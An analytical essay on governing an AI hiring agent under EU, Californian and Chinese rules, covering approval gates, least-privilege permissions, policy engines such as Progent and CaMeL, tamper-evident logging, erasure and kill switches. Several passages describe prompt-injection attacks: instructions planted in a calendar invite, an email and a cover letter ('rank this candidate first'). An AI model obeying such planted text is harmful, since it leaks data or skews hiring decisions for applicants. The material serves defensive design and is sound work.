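4. The policy engine compares the call with the delegated authority and the rules of the EU configuration. For a rejection, it asks a recruiter.
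5. If the recruiter approves, the enforcement point releases the email and the log records who approved it.

The approval has to cover that exact address and text. Otherwise the agent could obtain approval for one rejection and send another.

The first two steps are the least settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its identity to that of the person who approves. It also asks how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback (NCCoE,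 *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

Existing standards cover part of what agent permissions need to specify. OAuth, which lets one program use another on a person's behalf, can limit an agent to sending email. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient or the task. They also cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment.

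Many people avoid the problem by sharing their own passwords with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*. For the multinational, this would be a legal mistake as well as a security one. If the agent logs in as the recruiter, the trace will show that she rejected the applicant, even if she never saw the application. The EU and California rules both depend on whether a person was really involved.

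### Narrow, short-lived permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply it at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the details of the call, the data returned, and the authority the agent passes to other agents.

The hiring agent doesn't need the email tool while it ranks candidates. When it sends an email, the recipient's address should match the one on the application. To book an interview, it needs a manager's free slots but not the titles of her meetings. If it gives a CV to a second agent for translation, that agent needs only the text.

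IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A recruiter who can open only French files therefore can't give her agent access to the files in Singapore. The rule does less to limit a central engineer who can already open everything.

Permissions should also expire. NIST warns that a static key works for anyone who obtains it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief could email every applicant with a key valid for a year, but could send at most one email with a token limited to five minutes and one message. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the agent's basic identity from its authority to act, which the system grants only after checking the specific call.

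An access token with a fixed expiry time can outlast the task it was issued for. If a hiring manager cancels a vacancy at noon, a token valid until five still lets the agent invite people to interviews. The policy engine should therefore check both that the token is valid and that the vacancy is still open.

Where the check is placed also matters. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The engine blocks the request because the user only gave the assistant permission to read the calendar and because the request came from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to detect that the text is an attack.

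A check close to the agent can identify where a request came from, but another program might bypass it. The email service can check every message it sends, but it may have access only to a valid credential and an outside address. The multinational could use both checks. Its engine would examine the whole run, and its email service would block any rejection email that arrives without a recruiter's approval code.

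### One permission table for China and the EU

China's three classes of decision and the EU's oversight duty fit in one table because they cover different things. The classes set out who decides, while the EU duty requires that a competent person be able to step in, even when the agent acts on its own.

| Action | Class under China's Opinions | Engine's answer | Approver | How a person can step in, as the EU requires |
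|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application | Agent may decide | Allow | None | Pause the agent |
| Save a ranking | Agent may decide | Allow | None | Disregard or change the ranking |
| Book an interview | Agent may decide | Allow | None | Cancel or move the interview |
| Send a rejection | User must authorise | Ask a person | Trained recruiter | Read the application and refuse |
| Make a job offer | Only the user may decide | Refuse | None; the agent can't request it | Make the decision without the agent |

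The multinational chooses the classes itself. If a regulator later required authorisation for interview bookings, engineers would change one row in the Chinese configuration and leave the EU version alone.

The approver column needs the most care. Under the Opinions, the agent's user has the final say and could be a hiring manager with no training in how the agent works, but the AI Act requires the overseer to be competent. The company can satisfy both with one setting that lets only trained recruiters use the agent for rejections.

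Companies also need to specify how long an approval lasts. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can last for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but contains something suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. The hiring agent could have standing permission to send interview reminders, but it should need new approval for each rejection.

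### Sorting actions into tiers

Singapore's framework includes a worked example of how to decide which actions need approval. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its internal IT request system with an agent. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

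About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent resolves these itself and confirms the solution with the requester, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

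The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates for any tier. It is evidence that a company can run such a system, but weaker evidence that Dayos set the boundaries between tiers correctly.

The three questions apply to hiring better than the percentages do. Most IT requests are easy to undo, but the hiring agent proposes about 75,000 irreversible rejections for every 100,000 applications. Dayos could also sort each request as a whole, whereas a single job application involves both harmless actions and a serious one.

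The agent appears much more automated when measured by tool calls than by applications. At 20 tool calls for each of 400 applications, it makes 8,000 calls a day, of which 300 are rejections. If only rejections need approval, the agent makes 96% of its calls alone, but a person has to approve a rejection in 75% of applications. A company that reports only the 96% figure to a regulator would make its recruiters' role look smaller than it is.

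### What external enforcement has stopped

Three systems from spring 2025 show what a policy engine can achieve in tests. Two have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about tool names and the details of calls, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any change that adds a permission needs approval.

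In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that includes summarising recent emails. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction deceives the model that writes the rules, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the rule changes needed approval.

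A 1% success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 69 attempts would give the attacker even odds of succeeding at least once. Benchmark averages don't translate directly into odds for one attacker, but an attacker could easily submit 69 job applications under different names.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies a more serious gap for a hiring agent. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't address attacks on the text the model produces. If an applicant hides "rank this candidate first" in a cover letter, the agent can save a wrong ranking through a permitted call. The paper also warns that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write.

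*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to make a bank transfer (the trigger) and the recipient isn't a family member (the condition), it must ask the user (the response). The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all the hazardous actions in tests of household robots, and all the traffic violations in tests of self-driving cars. The checks took milliseconds.

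The results were worse when OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules. For the robots, about 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. They also prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. A current model would probably do better, but the multinational should still have lawyers look for missing rules, because these may go unnoticed, while a rule that blocks too much soon leads to complaints.

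Surapani and colleagues describe CaMeL, which instead derives the agent's plan from the user's request and carries it out with a special interpreter, so that text from outsiders can't add a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also labels data by origin and checks those labels before each tool call. A cover letter could still affect what the model writes about an applicant, but it couldn't cause the agent to email the other applicants' files.

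According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: restricting the list of tools, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's instructions after that text. The loss of usefulness is comparatively modest. The paper also examines attacks that spread from one agent to another, for instance through a database that both can read.

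*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing plans in a restricted form of Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. Designs that separate planning from outside text are also somewhat less flexible. This matters less for a hiring agent, which follows much the same steps for every applicant, than for an agent that has to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

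### When allowed steps add up to a violation

A policy engine that checks each call separately can approve every step of an unlawful sequence. For example, an applicant for the Lyon job might ask for a ground-floor interview room because she uses a wheelchair.

| Step | Proposed action | Judged alone | Judged with the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read her application | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Read her access request | Allow, because the agent books rooms | Allow, and mark the run as containing health data |
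| 3 | Book a ground-floor room | Allow | Allow, because she gave the data for this purpose |
| 4 | Rank her against other candidates | Allow | Refuse, because the health data is still in the prompt |

By the fourth step, the harness is sending the model the candidate's access request along with her CV, so her disability could affect her ranking. Asking a recruiter to approve the ranking wouldn't help much, because the recruiter would see the result but not what had influenced it. The same four actions would have been harmless if the agent had ranked her before reading the request. Engineers can solve the problem by ranking candidates in a separate run that never receives access requests.

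Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for rules of this kind. Each rule $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1],$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is its path through the first $i$ steps, $s^*$ is the action it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is a record that all the company's agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. In the wheelchair case, it is 1 if $P_i$ includes reading health data and $s^*$ is a ranking, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary permission is a simpler rule that ignores $P_i$ and $\Sigma$.

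The engine needs the shared record $\Sigma$ to catch violations that span several runs. For example, the scheduling run might write "wheelchair access" in a calendar that the ranking run reads the next day. The ranking run would then have seen health data without ever opening an access request, so the engine can catch the problem only if $\Sigma$ records that the calendar entry contains health data.

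To combine its rules, the engine calculates

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j),$$

which Kaptein and colleagues interpret as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. It can then let the action proceed, pause for a person, or stop the task. Across all agents, the company tries to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum v_T\Big] \le B,$$

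where $v_T$ is the score at the last step of a task. With 100 applications in progress and a final score of 0.001 for each, the expected total is 0.1. The goal has to include useful work because an engine that refuses everything would stay within any budget.

The product gives the correct probability only if the rules fail independently. Small scores also accumulate quickly. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, which could block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend recording what new rules would have done before enforcing them.

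Using the score from the last step is also risky. One of the paper's example rules returns a positive score only when the agent is about to send data outside the company. If the agent leaks a file and then saves a harmless note, the final score for that rule is zero, so the leak doesn't count toward the budget. Using the highest score in the run would avoid this.

Nobody yet has enough labelled records to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, and the paper reports no experiments. At least two of its authors work for Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine and currently treats the scores as measures of severity. A budget doesn't suit binding rules, because the law doesn't permit a company a certain number of unlawful rejections each year. The multinational should therefore block any action that would break a binding rule, and use the budget for guidance and doubtful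 cases.

Path rules can catch only sequences someone has anticipated. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent gathers across its tools to what its task requires. Broad rules leave fewer gaps but interrupt more often. For example, a company might require approval for any message an agent sends after reading text from outsiders. This rule makes sense for an agent that mostly reads internal files, but the hiring agent reads applications all day, so every message it sent would need approval.

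### How many approvals people can give

The table below assumes 8,000 tool calls a day and a limit of 120 careful reviews per recruiter. It also assumes that a careful review takes three minutes and a hurried one takes 30 seconds.

| Calls that need approval | Reviews a day | Hours at three minutes each | Recruiters needed | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 67 | 67 |
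| 30% | 2,400 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 800 | 40 | 7 | 7 |
| Rejections only (3.75%) | 300 | 15 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 80 | 4 | 1 | 0.7 |

Approving every call would take more people than doing the work without an agent. If every tool call led to a proposed rule change and only 6% of the changes needed approval, as in Progent's test, recruiters would still have 480 extra decisions a day. Because its agent is fairly predictable, the multinational could avoid most of these decisions by writing fixed rules and automatically refusing any change that expands the agent's permissions.

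The last column shows how tempting it is to hurry. NIST compares the danger to an attack in which criminals send so many login requests to a person's phone that the person eventually approves one. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often can train people to click "allow", and the log will still show that a person approved each action.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that agents ask for approval less often and give reviewers more information each time. For a rejection, the screen would show the email, the application, the sources that influenced the proposal, and options to approve once, edit or refuse. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, since very low figures may mean they are approving requests automatically.

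The overruling rate is hard to interpret over short periods. If 2% of proposed rejections are mistakes, a recruiter who reviews 100 a day and catches every mistake would still overrule nothing on about one day in eight. Planted errors give a clearer result because the company knows the right answers.

Reviewing a 10% sample of rejections would take 1.5 hours a day instead of 15. But with 1,500 mistaken rejections a year and recruiters who catch 90% of the errors they see, the company would wrongly reject 1,365 applicants, compared with 150 if recruiters reviewed every rejection. Sampling suits actions that a person can undo, as in Dayos's lowest tier. It can also reveal a systematic fault in rejections if the company holds each day's batch until someone has checked the sample.

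Tiers reduce the work of review while keeping it for serious actions, but they don't reduce the number of those actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose doing more of the oversight in advance. Before the agent starts work, a responsible person sets its rules, its values and the conditions for asking for help. That person later inspects the results and revises the rules. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that looking only at overall patterns can reveal harm too late.

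A recruiter could decide in advance, for example, that the agent may reschedule an interview twice without asking but must stop before rejecting more than 90% of the applicants for one vacancy. This replaces many small interruptions with a few decisions that she has time to consider. The method can still fail if she omits an important rule, the software represents a rule badly, the agent doesn't follow the rules, or nobody inspects the results properly. Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk that the method gives people an illusion of control.

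They say this kind of oversight is arguably consistent with Article 14 of the AI Act. But it is a poor substitute for reviewing rejections, because the GDPR and California's rules concern human involvement in the particular decision. A recruiter who set the rules in March hasn't considered an application that arrives in June. The multinational can replace most other approvals with advance rules, but it will still need about 15 hours of review a day unless it can lawfully automate rejections and accepts the duties that come with that.

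## Keeping records that one rule demands and another limits

The multinational must keep the record of every approval long enough to satisfy one rule but not so long that it breaks another. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months once its duties apply to hiring systems, and California already requires four years. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but it forbids companies to keep personal data longer than their purpose requires and gives people a right to demand its erasure.

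The four-year rule covers employment records, including automated-decision data, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The four years start when the employer makes the record or the decision it concerns, whichever is later. Data Protection Report's *California's anti employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) notes that the regulations also cover technology that only assists a human decision. So if a recruiter reviews every rejection, the multinational could be exempt from California's notice and opt-out duties, but it would still have to follow the retention rule.

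### What the exceptions resolve

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR does not cover data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law. The AI Act is EU law, so an applicant in Lyon can't make the multinational erase logs that the Act requires. The Act also makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data-protection law. The sensible way to read the two laws together is that the company keeps the logs the AI Act requires and erases the rest.

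The duty requires much less than the whole file. The AI Act requires a log of events, but for hiring systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. Driouich and colleagues check for six fields: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. Since these include only a reference to the input, the multinational could erase a CV on request and keep its reference number. Before December 2027, the duty doesn't bind the multinational, so it can't use the AI Act to refuse erasure.

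Article 17 also has an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. If a rejected applicant threatens to sue, the multinational can keep her file until the dispute ends. It would struggle to justify keeping all 75,000 rejected applicants' files in case any of them sues, because the exception covers only what is necessary.

California's privacy law also gives people a right to deletion, with an exception for data that a company must keep by law. The rules therefore mostly fit together within each legal system. Conflicts arise when one file comes under both, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, not those in California's regulations.

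### Erasing content without breaking the log

Even where the law is clear, engineers have to design for an auditor who wants a log that nobody can alter and an applicant who may have a right to remove part of it. They can satisfy both by splitting each log entry in two. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) writes a short event record for each action and stores the content separately in encrypted form.

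The recorder captures the action the model proposed, the policy engine's decision, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. It also captures the sources the agent had read, the software versions and the chain of delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning may contain private information and some model providers forbid customers to log it.

For one rejection, the hiring agent could divide the material like this:

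| Event record, readable by auditors | Content, encrypted with the applicant's key |
|---|---|
| Random numbers for the event and the applicant | Name, address and CV |
| Time, tool and regional configuration | Text of the rejection email |
| Engine's answer and version of the rule | Agent's reasons for proposing the rejection |
| Approver's staff number | Any notes the recruiter made |
| Hash of the content | Random value used in making the hash |

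A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different code. In Flight Recorder, each event record $e_i$ contains the hash of the one before it,

$$p_i = H(e_{i-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41.

The recorder also groups the records into batches, of 100 in the main tests. It combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash $M_t$ remains for batch $t$. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The recorder then links each batch to the previous one:

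$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1}),$$

where $\parallel$ means joining two values end to end. The company publishes $R_t$, which is only 32 bytes long and contains no personal data, somewhere it can't change it later.

Without that outside copy, an administrator could edit a record and recompute every later hash. Zhang (2026) presents a similar log for agents on personal computers in *Right to History*, and concedes that someone with full control of the machine could still rebuild its Merkle tree. In Zhang's measurements, proving that one record belongs to a log of 10,000 takes 448 bytes, or fourteen hashes. The multinational could use such a proof to show a court that a particular approval was in the log without revealing anyone else's.

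Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain log revealed none of the tampering. The hash chain alone caught nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing the last event because no later record contained its hash. Adding the batches caught them all. They needed the published copy to detect a forked log, in which a company keeps two versions and shows them to different people. A company that reports to several authorities has an obvious opportunity to do this, so the multinational shouldn't skip publishing the copy.

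The perfect scores are unsurprising, since they follow from the properties of hashes, and most of the tests used simulated agents. The figures for time, storage and fees are more informative. Logging each event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. At 8,000 tool calls a day, the hiring agent would spend less than half a second a day on logging and fill about a gigabyte a year, not counting the content. Publishing the batch hashes on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $46 a year at the fees the paper assumes. A blockchain isn't essential, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a timestamping service may be cheaper if everyone involved has agreed to trust it.

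Flight Recorder's encryption suits audits better than erasure. It derives every key from one master secret:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, i),$$

where HKDF is a standard function for turning one secret into many keys, $K_t$ is the key for a batch and $k_{t,i}$ is the key for a single event. A company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But the function always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who still has $K_t$ can recreate a deleted event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that erasure means destroying or replacing the batch key material. If the master secret survives, the first formula can recreate the batch key as well. And a batch of 100 events, at 20 tool calls per application, contains the data of at least five applicants, four of whom may not have asked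 for anything.

The separate keys that the multinational uses for deletion should instead be random, with one for each applicant in each region. When an applicant has a right to erasure, the software destroys her key in that region and records the deletion, and the rule it followed, as a new event. The chain can still be verified because it depends on hashes, not on the content. Each region also needs a separate chain, because the company couldn't discard a batch containing both European and Californian events when the shorter retention period ended.

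The keys need backups, since accidentally losing a key would destroy records that the law requires. But a backup can restore a key that the company meant to destroy. If the company keeps key backups for 30 days, erasure is complete only when the last backup containing the key expires.

Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying keys may not satisfy the GDPR everywhere. They say this depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and whether anyone can link the remaining metadata to a person. They present the method as an operational mechanism, don't claim that it is legally sufficient, and didn't test erasure.

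The metadata is a weakness for a hiring agent. If only one person applied for a vacancy in Lyon on a given day, a record showing a rejection for that vacancy at 14:02 still identifies her. Hashes can leak information too. A French mobile number has only eight unknown digits after its 06 or 07 prefix, so a computer can hash all 200 million possibilities and find the match. The table therefore includes a random value, which the software mixes into the content before hashing and encrypts with the same key. Once the key is gone, nobody can repeat the calculation.

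### When a court stops the deletion

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduces their articles. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), a New York magistrate judge's order of 13 May 2025, directed OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required deletion. The order made no exception for any region.

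According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of its models by other companies' software, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order had no effect on business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI never stored their data. The multinational can't protect its applicants by not storing their data, because the AI Act and California's regulations require it to keep records.

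OpenAI argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it was keeping. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order and countered that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear about the case and delete the evidence. A district judge rejected OpenAI's challenge in June and called a similar inference permissible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Selective deletion could also distort the multinational's records. If applicants who request erasure differ from those who don't, a bias test on the remaining files will be skewed.

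The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. By then, European users' deleted chats had been under the order for four and a half months. The exclusion depended on where a request was made, not where the user lived, so it didn't cover a French user's chats from a trip to New York. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the requests came from.

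A court can also make a company hand over records it has kept. In January 2026, the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified chats (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In a later motion, the publishers said that OpenAI's first version contained over 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per chat, and that the magistrate judge called it "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

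In a motion filed in July, the news outlets asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May order and, as a result, had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Whether or not the allegation is true, the multinational could easily build the same fault into its own system. Software that destroys expired keys every night may permanently destroy evidence on the evening a court order arrives. The software should check a list of legal holds before it destroys any key. Each hold should specify the people, vacancies, dates and regions it covers, so that a dispute about one job in San Francisco doesn't freeze every file in Paris.

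Giving each applicant a separate random key also limits what a court order exposes. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains a batch key, for instance by subpoena, can read the whole batch. With separate keys, the multinational could produce the event records first and then unlock only the files the court names. This wouldn't have settled OpenAI's dispute, because the text of the chats was the evidence.

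### What a complete log can leave unproved

A complete, unaltered log can still lack the information needed to answer an overseer's question. Janssen argues that a record can support a legal finding only if it contains both a label that connects the event to a legal category and the relation the finding depends on, such as where information came from or whether someone's authority was still valid.

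In Janssen's main example, one agent at a company is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that each agent stayed within its permissions. A regulator wants to know whether information from the documents reached the traders, and the log doesn't show that, however carefully it is hashed.

The hiring agent raises similar questions.

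| Question | What a plain log shows | What the record needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Did an applicant's disability affect her ranking? | The agent read a request and later saved a ranking | A label marking the request as health data, and a list of what was in the prompt when the model ranked her |
| Did personal data leave the EU? | The agent called a calendar service | The kind of data sent, and the service's location |
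| Did the recruiter have authority over this vacancy? | The agent used her delegation | Its scope, start and end dates, and whether anyone had revoked it |

Even with these additions, the record only partly answers the first question. If the health data was never in the prompt, it can't have influenced the ranking directly. If it was in the prompt, the record shows only that it could have influenced the ranking.

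Janssen predicts that logging more events without adding labels and relations will bring less and less benefit. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer some indirect support from a simulated attack, in which they searched for the one safety check that mattered. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of labelled fields returned only the correct one. They planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so the result shows that labels make a log easier to search, but not that experts would reach better legal findings with a labelled log.

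Labels suit a modular agent fairly well because the common core can record the facts in one format and each regional module can attach its own legal categories. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room might get one label under the GDPR and another under California's disability rules.

The company has to attach those labels before it destroys an applicant's key, because nobody can classify her documents afterward. But a readable label such as "health data" beside her applicant number is itself sensitive information about her for as long as someone can link the number to her name. One compromise is to encrypt the label with her content and leave only the result of the check in the event record. After erasure, the company could still prove that a check for health data ran before the ranking and passed, but it could no longer prove that the result was correct.

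### Three candidates

Suppose the agent proposes to reject three women, a recruiter approves, and each woman receives her rejection on 1 March 2028. The first lives in Lyon and applied for a job there. The second lives in Oakland and applied for a job in San Francisco. The third lives in Lyon and applied for the same job in San Francisco. None has threatened to sue. The company's lawyers have set a limit of twelve months for files in the EU, since the GDPR doesn't set one. On 1 November 2028, all three ask the company to erase their data.

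| | Lyon to Lyon | Oakland to San Francisco | Lyon to San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum period ends | 1 September 2028, for logs | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2032 |
| Planned deletion | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2032 | No date clearly satisfies both laws |
| Response to the request | Erase | Refuse until 2032 | California requires the file; the GDPR may require its erasure |

In the first case, the six months have passed, so the Paris module destroys her key. It can also delete her event records and keep only their hashes, which an auditor still needs to check the rest of the batch. If she had asked in June, the company would have destroyed her CV but kept the log entries until September. Her CV and the log entries need separate keys if any of those entries contain encrypted details that the logging duty covers.

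The Oakland candidate's request is equally easy to answer. California's retention rule requires the company to keep her file, and the state's privacy law lets the company refuse her request for that reason. Separate regional modules handle both women's requests correctly, and neither module has to account for the other's rules.

The third woman's file needs both modules at once. The GDPR may not apply if the California subsidiary recruits her directly, but it does apply if the French subsidiary collects her application or runs the servers that process it. In that second case, keeping one copy in Paris and another in California, each on its local schedule, doesn't solve the problem. Destroying only the Paris key leaves the California copy readable, and the GDPR may still protect that copy, directly or through the contract under which the French subsidiary sent it, but destroying both keys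 breaks California's rule.

The company's best argument for keeping the file is the exception for legal claims, which also covers claims in courts outside Europe. California gives applicants three years to file a discrimination complaint with the state and usually another year to sue after the state closes the case, so a four-year file covers roughly the time in which she could bring a claim. But she hasn't complained, and a regulator might see the argument as a way to use one exception to bring in a California retention rule that the GDPR has excluded from another. The company can comply with both laws if the regulator accepts the argument, but otherwise the laws contradict each other, however the company arranges the keys.

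Engineers can still improve the company's position by encrypting her file with a key that only the legal department holds and stopping recruiters and the agent from using it, much as OpenAI restricted its preserved chats to a small legal and security team. This makes it easier to argue that the company keeps the file only for possible claims. The company could also avoid the problem by sending applications for California jobs directly to the California subsidiary, since the GDPR might then never apply. That would give the applicant less protection, and it would stop working if a manager in Dublin later considered her for another job.

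For the file it already has, the software should send the request to the company's lawyers and keep the key, because destroying it is irreversible. But the GDPR gives the company one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. The company is still keeping the file while it is locked, so if the lawyers haven't decided by 1 February 2029, the company will in practice have followed California's rule.

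## Deciding who can stop the agent

Stopping an agent at work is messier than keeping a disputed file locked while the company's lawyers decide what to do, because by the time someone gives the order, the agent has finished some actions and is partway through others. People also disagree about who may give the order. A regulator may insist on being able to stop the agent at once, while a customer may insist that no outsider can ever stop it.

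### Five kinds of stop

"Kill switch" can mean anything from refusing one email to switching off a model worldwide. The multinational could set up its stop controls like this:

| Stop | Who can trigger it | How fast it works | What it leaves half-done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The policy engine, or the recruiter whose approval it needs | Milliseconds for the engine, minutes for the recruiter | One applicant without an answer |
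| Pause a task | The recruiter who started it, or monitoring software | Before the next tool call | The rest of the batch, and perhaps one call with an unknown result |
| Revoke credentials | The security team | At once if services check each token with its issuer, otherwise when the token expires | Tasks that can still plan but can't act |
| Halt a region | The regional office | Seconds to minutes, while the order reaches every running copy | Every open vacancy there, with legal deadlines still running |
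| Withdraw a model | The model's developer or the central team, perhaps on a government's order | Minutes to switch off, weeks to replace | Vacancies in every region with only some applicants ranked |

Only a refusal leaves the rest of the agent's work undisturbed. After a pause, the harness can resume from the same prompt, but the prompt may be out of date. A candidate may have withdrawn or a manager may have filled the job, so the agent should read the file again before continuing.

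Revoking credentials is useful when nobody trusts the harness any more. The email and calendar services enforce the revocation themselves, so it works even if the harness fails to carry out a pause. But it may not stop other agents. If the hiring agent has passed a CV to a translation agent with its own credentials, that agent keeps working until someone stops it too.

Withdrawing a model interrupts rankings in every region. If the old model ranked half the applicants for a job and its replacement ranks the rest, the two sets of scores may not be comparable, so the company should rank everyone again. Restoring the old model can also take a lot of work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access to an internal model because of failures during a limited rollout. OpenAI studied the failures, added evaluations based on them, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and rebuilt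 parts of its monitoring before bringing the model back with restrictions.

### Stopping a batch of rejection letters

At five o'clock, the hiring agent starts sending 300 approved rejection letters for jobs at a new warehouse in Lyon, one every second. Two minutes later, when 120 have gone out, a recruiter discovers that the job criteria wrongly include a driving licence. Her colleagues had checked every application against those criteria, so they approved letters they should have refused.

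She pauses the task. If the harness makes a separate tool call for each letter, at most one more goes out. If it gave the email service the whole batch in a single call, pausing the harness doesn't stop the 180 letters in the service's queue, so someone has to stop the queue too.

Revoking the agent's credentials might not help either. If the email service doesn't check with the issuer whether a token has been revoked, a five-minute token issued at the start of the batch will work for another three minutes, just long enough to send the other 180 letters. If each token covered only one message, revocation would stop the batch at the next letter.

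The harness passed letter 121 to the email service, but the stop took effect before the service confirmed sending it. The trace therefore shows that the send started but has no record of it ending. If the agent tries again, the applicant may get two rejections, and if it doesn't, she may get none. Engineers usually solve this by giving each letter a unique number and having the email service ignore any number it has already handled, so the agent can safely try again.

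The company's database may also not match what applicants know. An agent that marks all 300 people as rejected before it sends any letters would leave about 180 of them rejected without their knowing. Managers looking for candidates would pass over them. The agent should change each person's status only after the service confirms that their letter was sent.

The remaining letters still have valid approvals, so pressing "resume" would send them. The stop should cancel those approvals, since the recruiters gave them under the wrong criteria. Reviewing 180 applications again takes nine hours at three minutes each. The company can't recall the first 120 letters, but it can write to those applicants and reopen their applications. Recruiters need email to do this, so a halt that disables all email from the Paris office would also delay the corrections.

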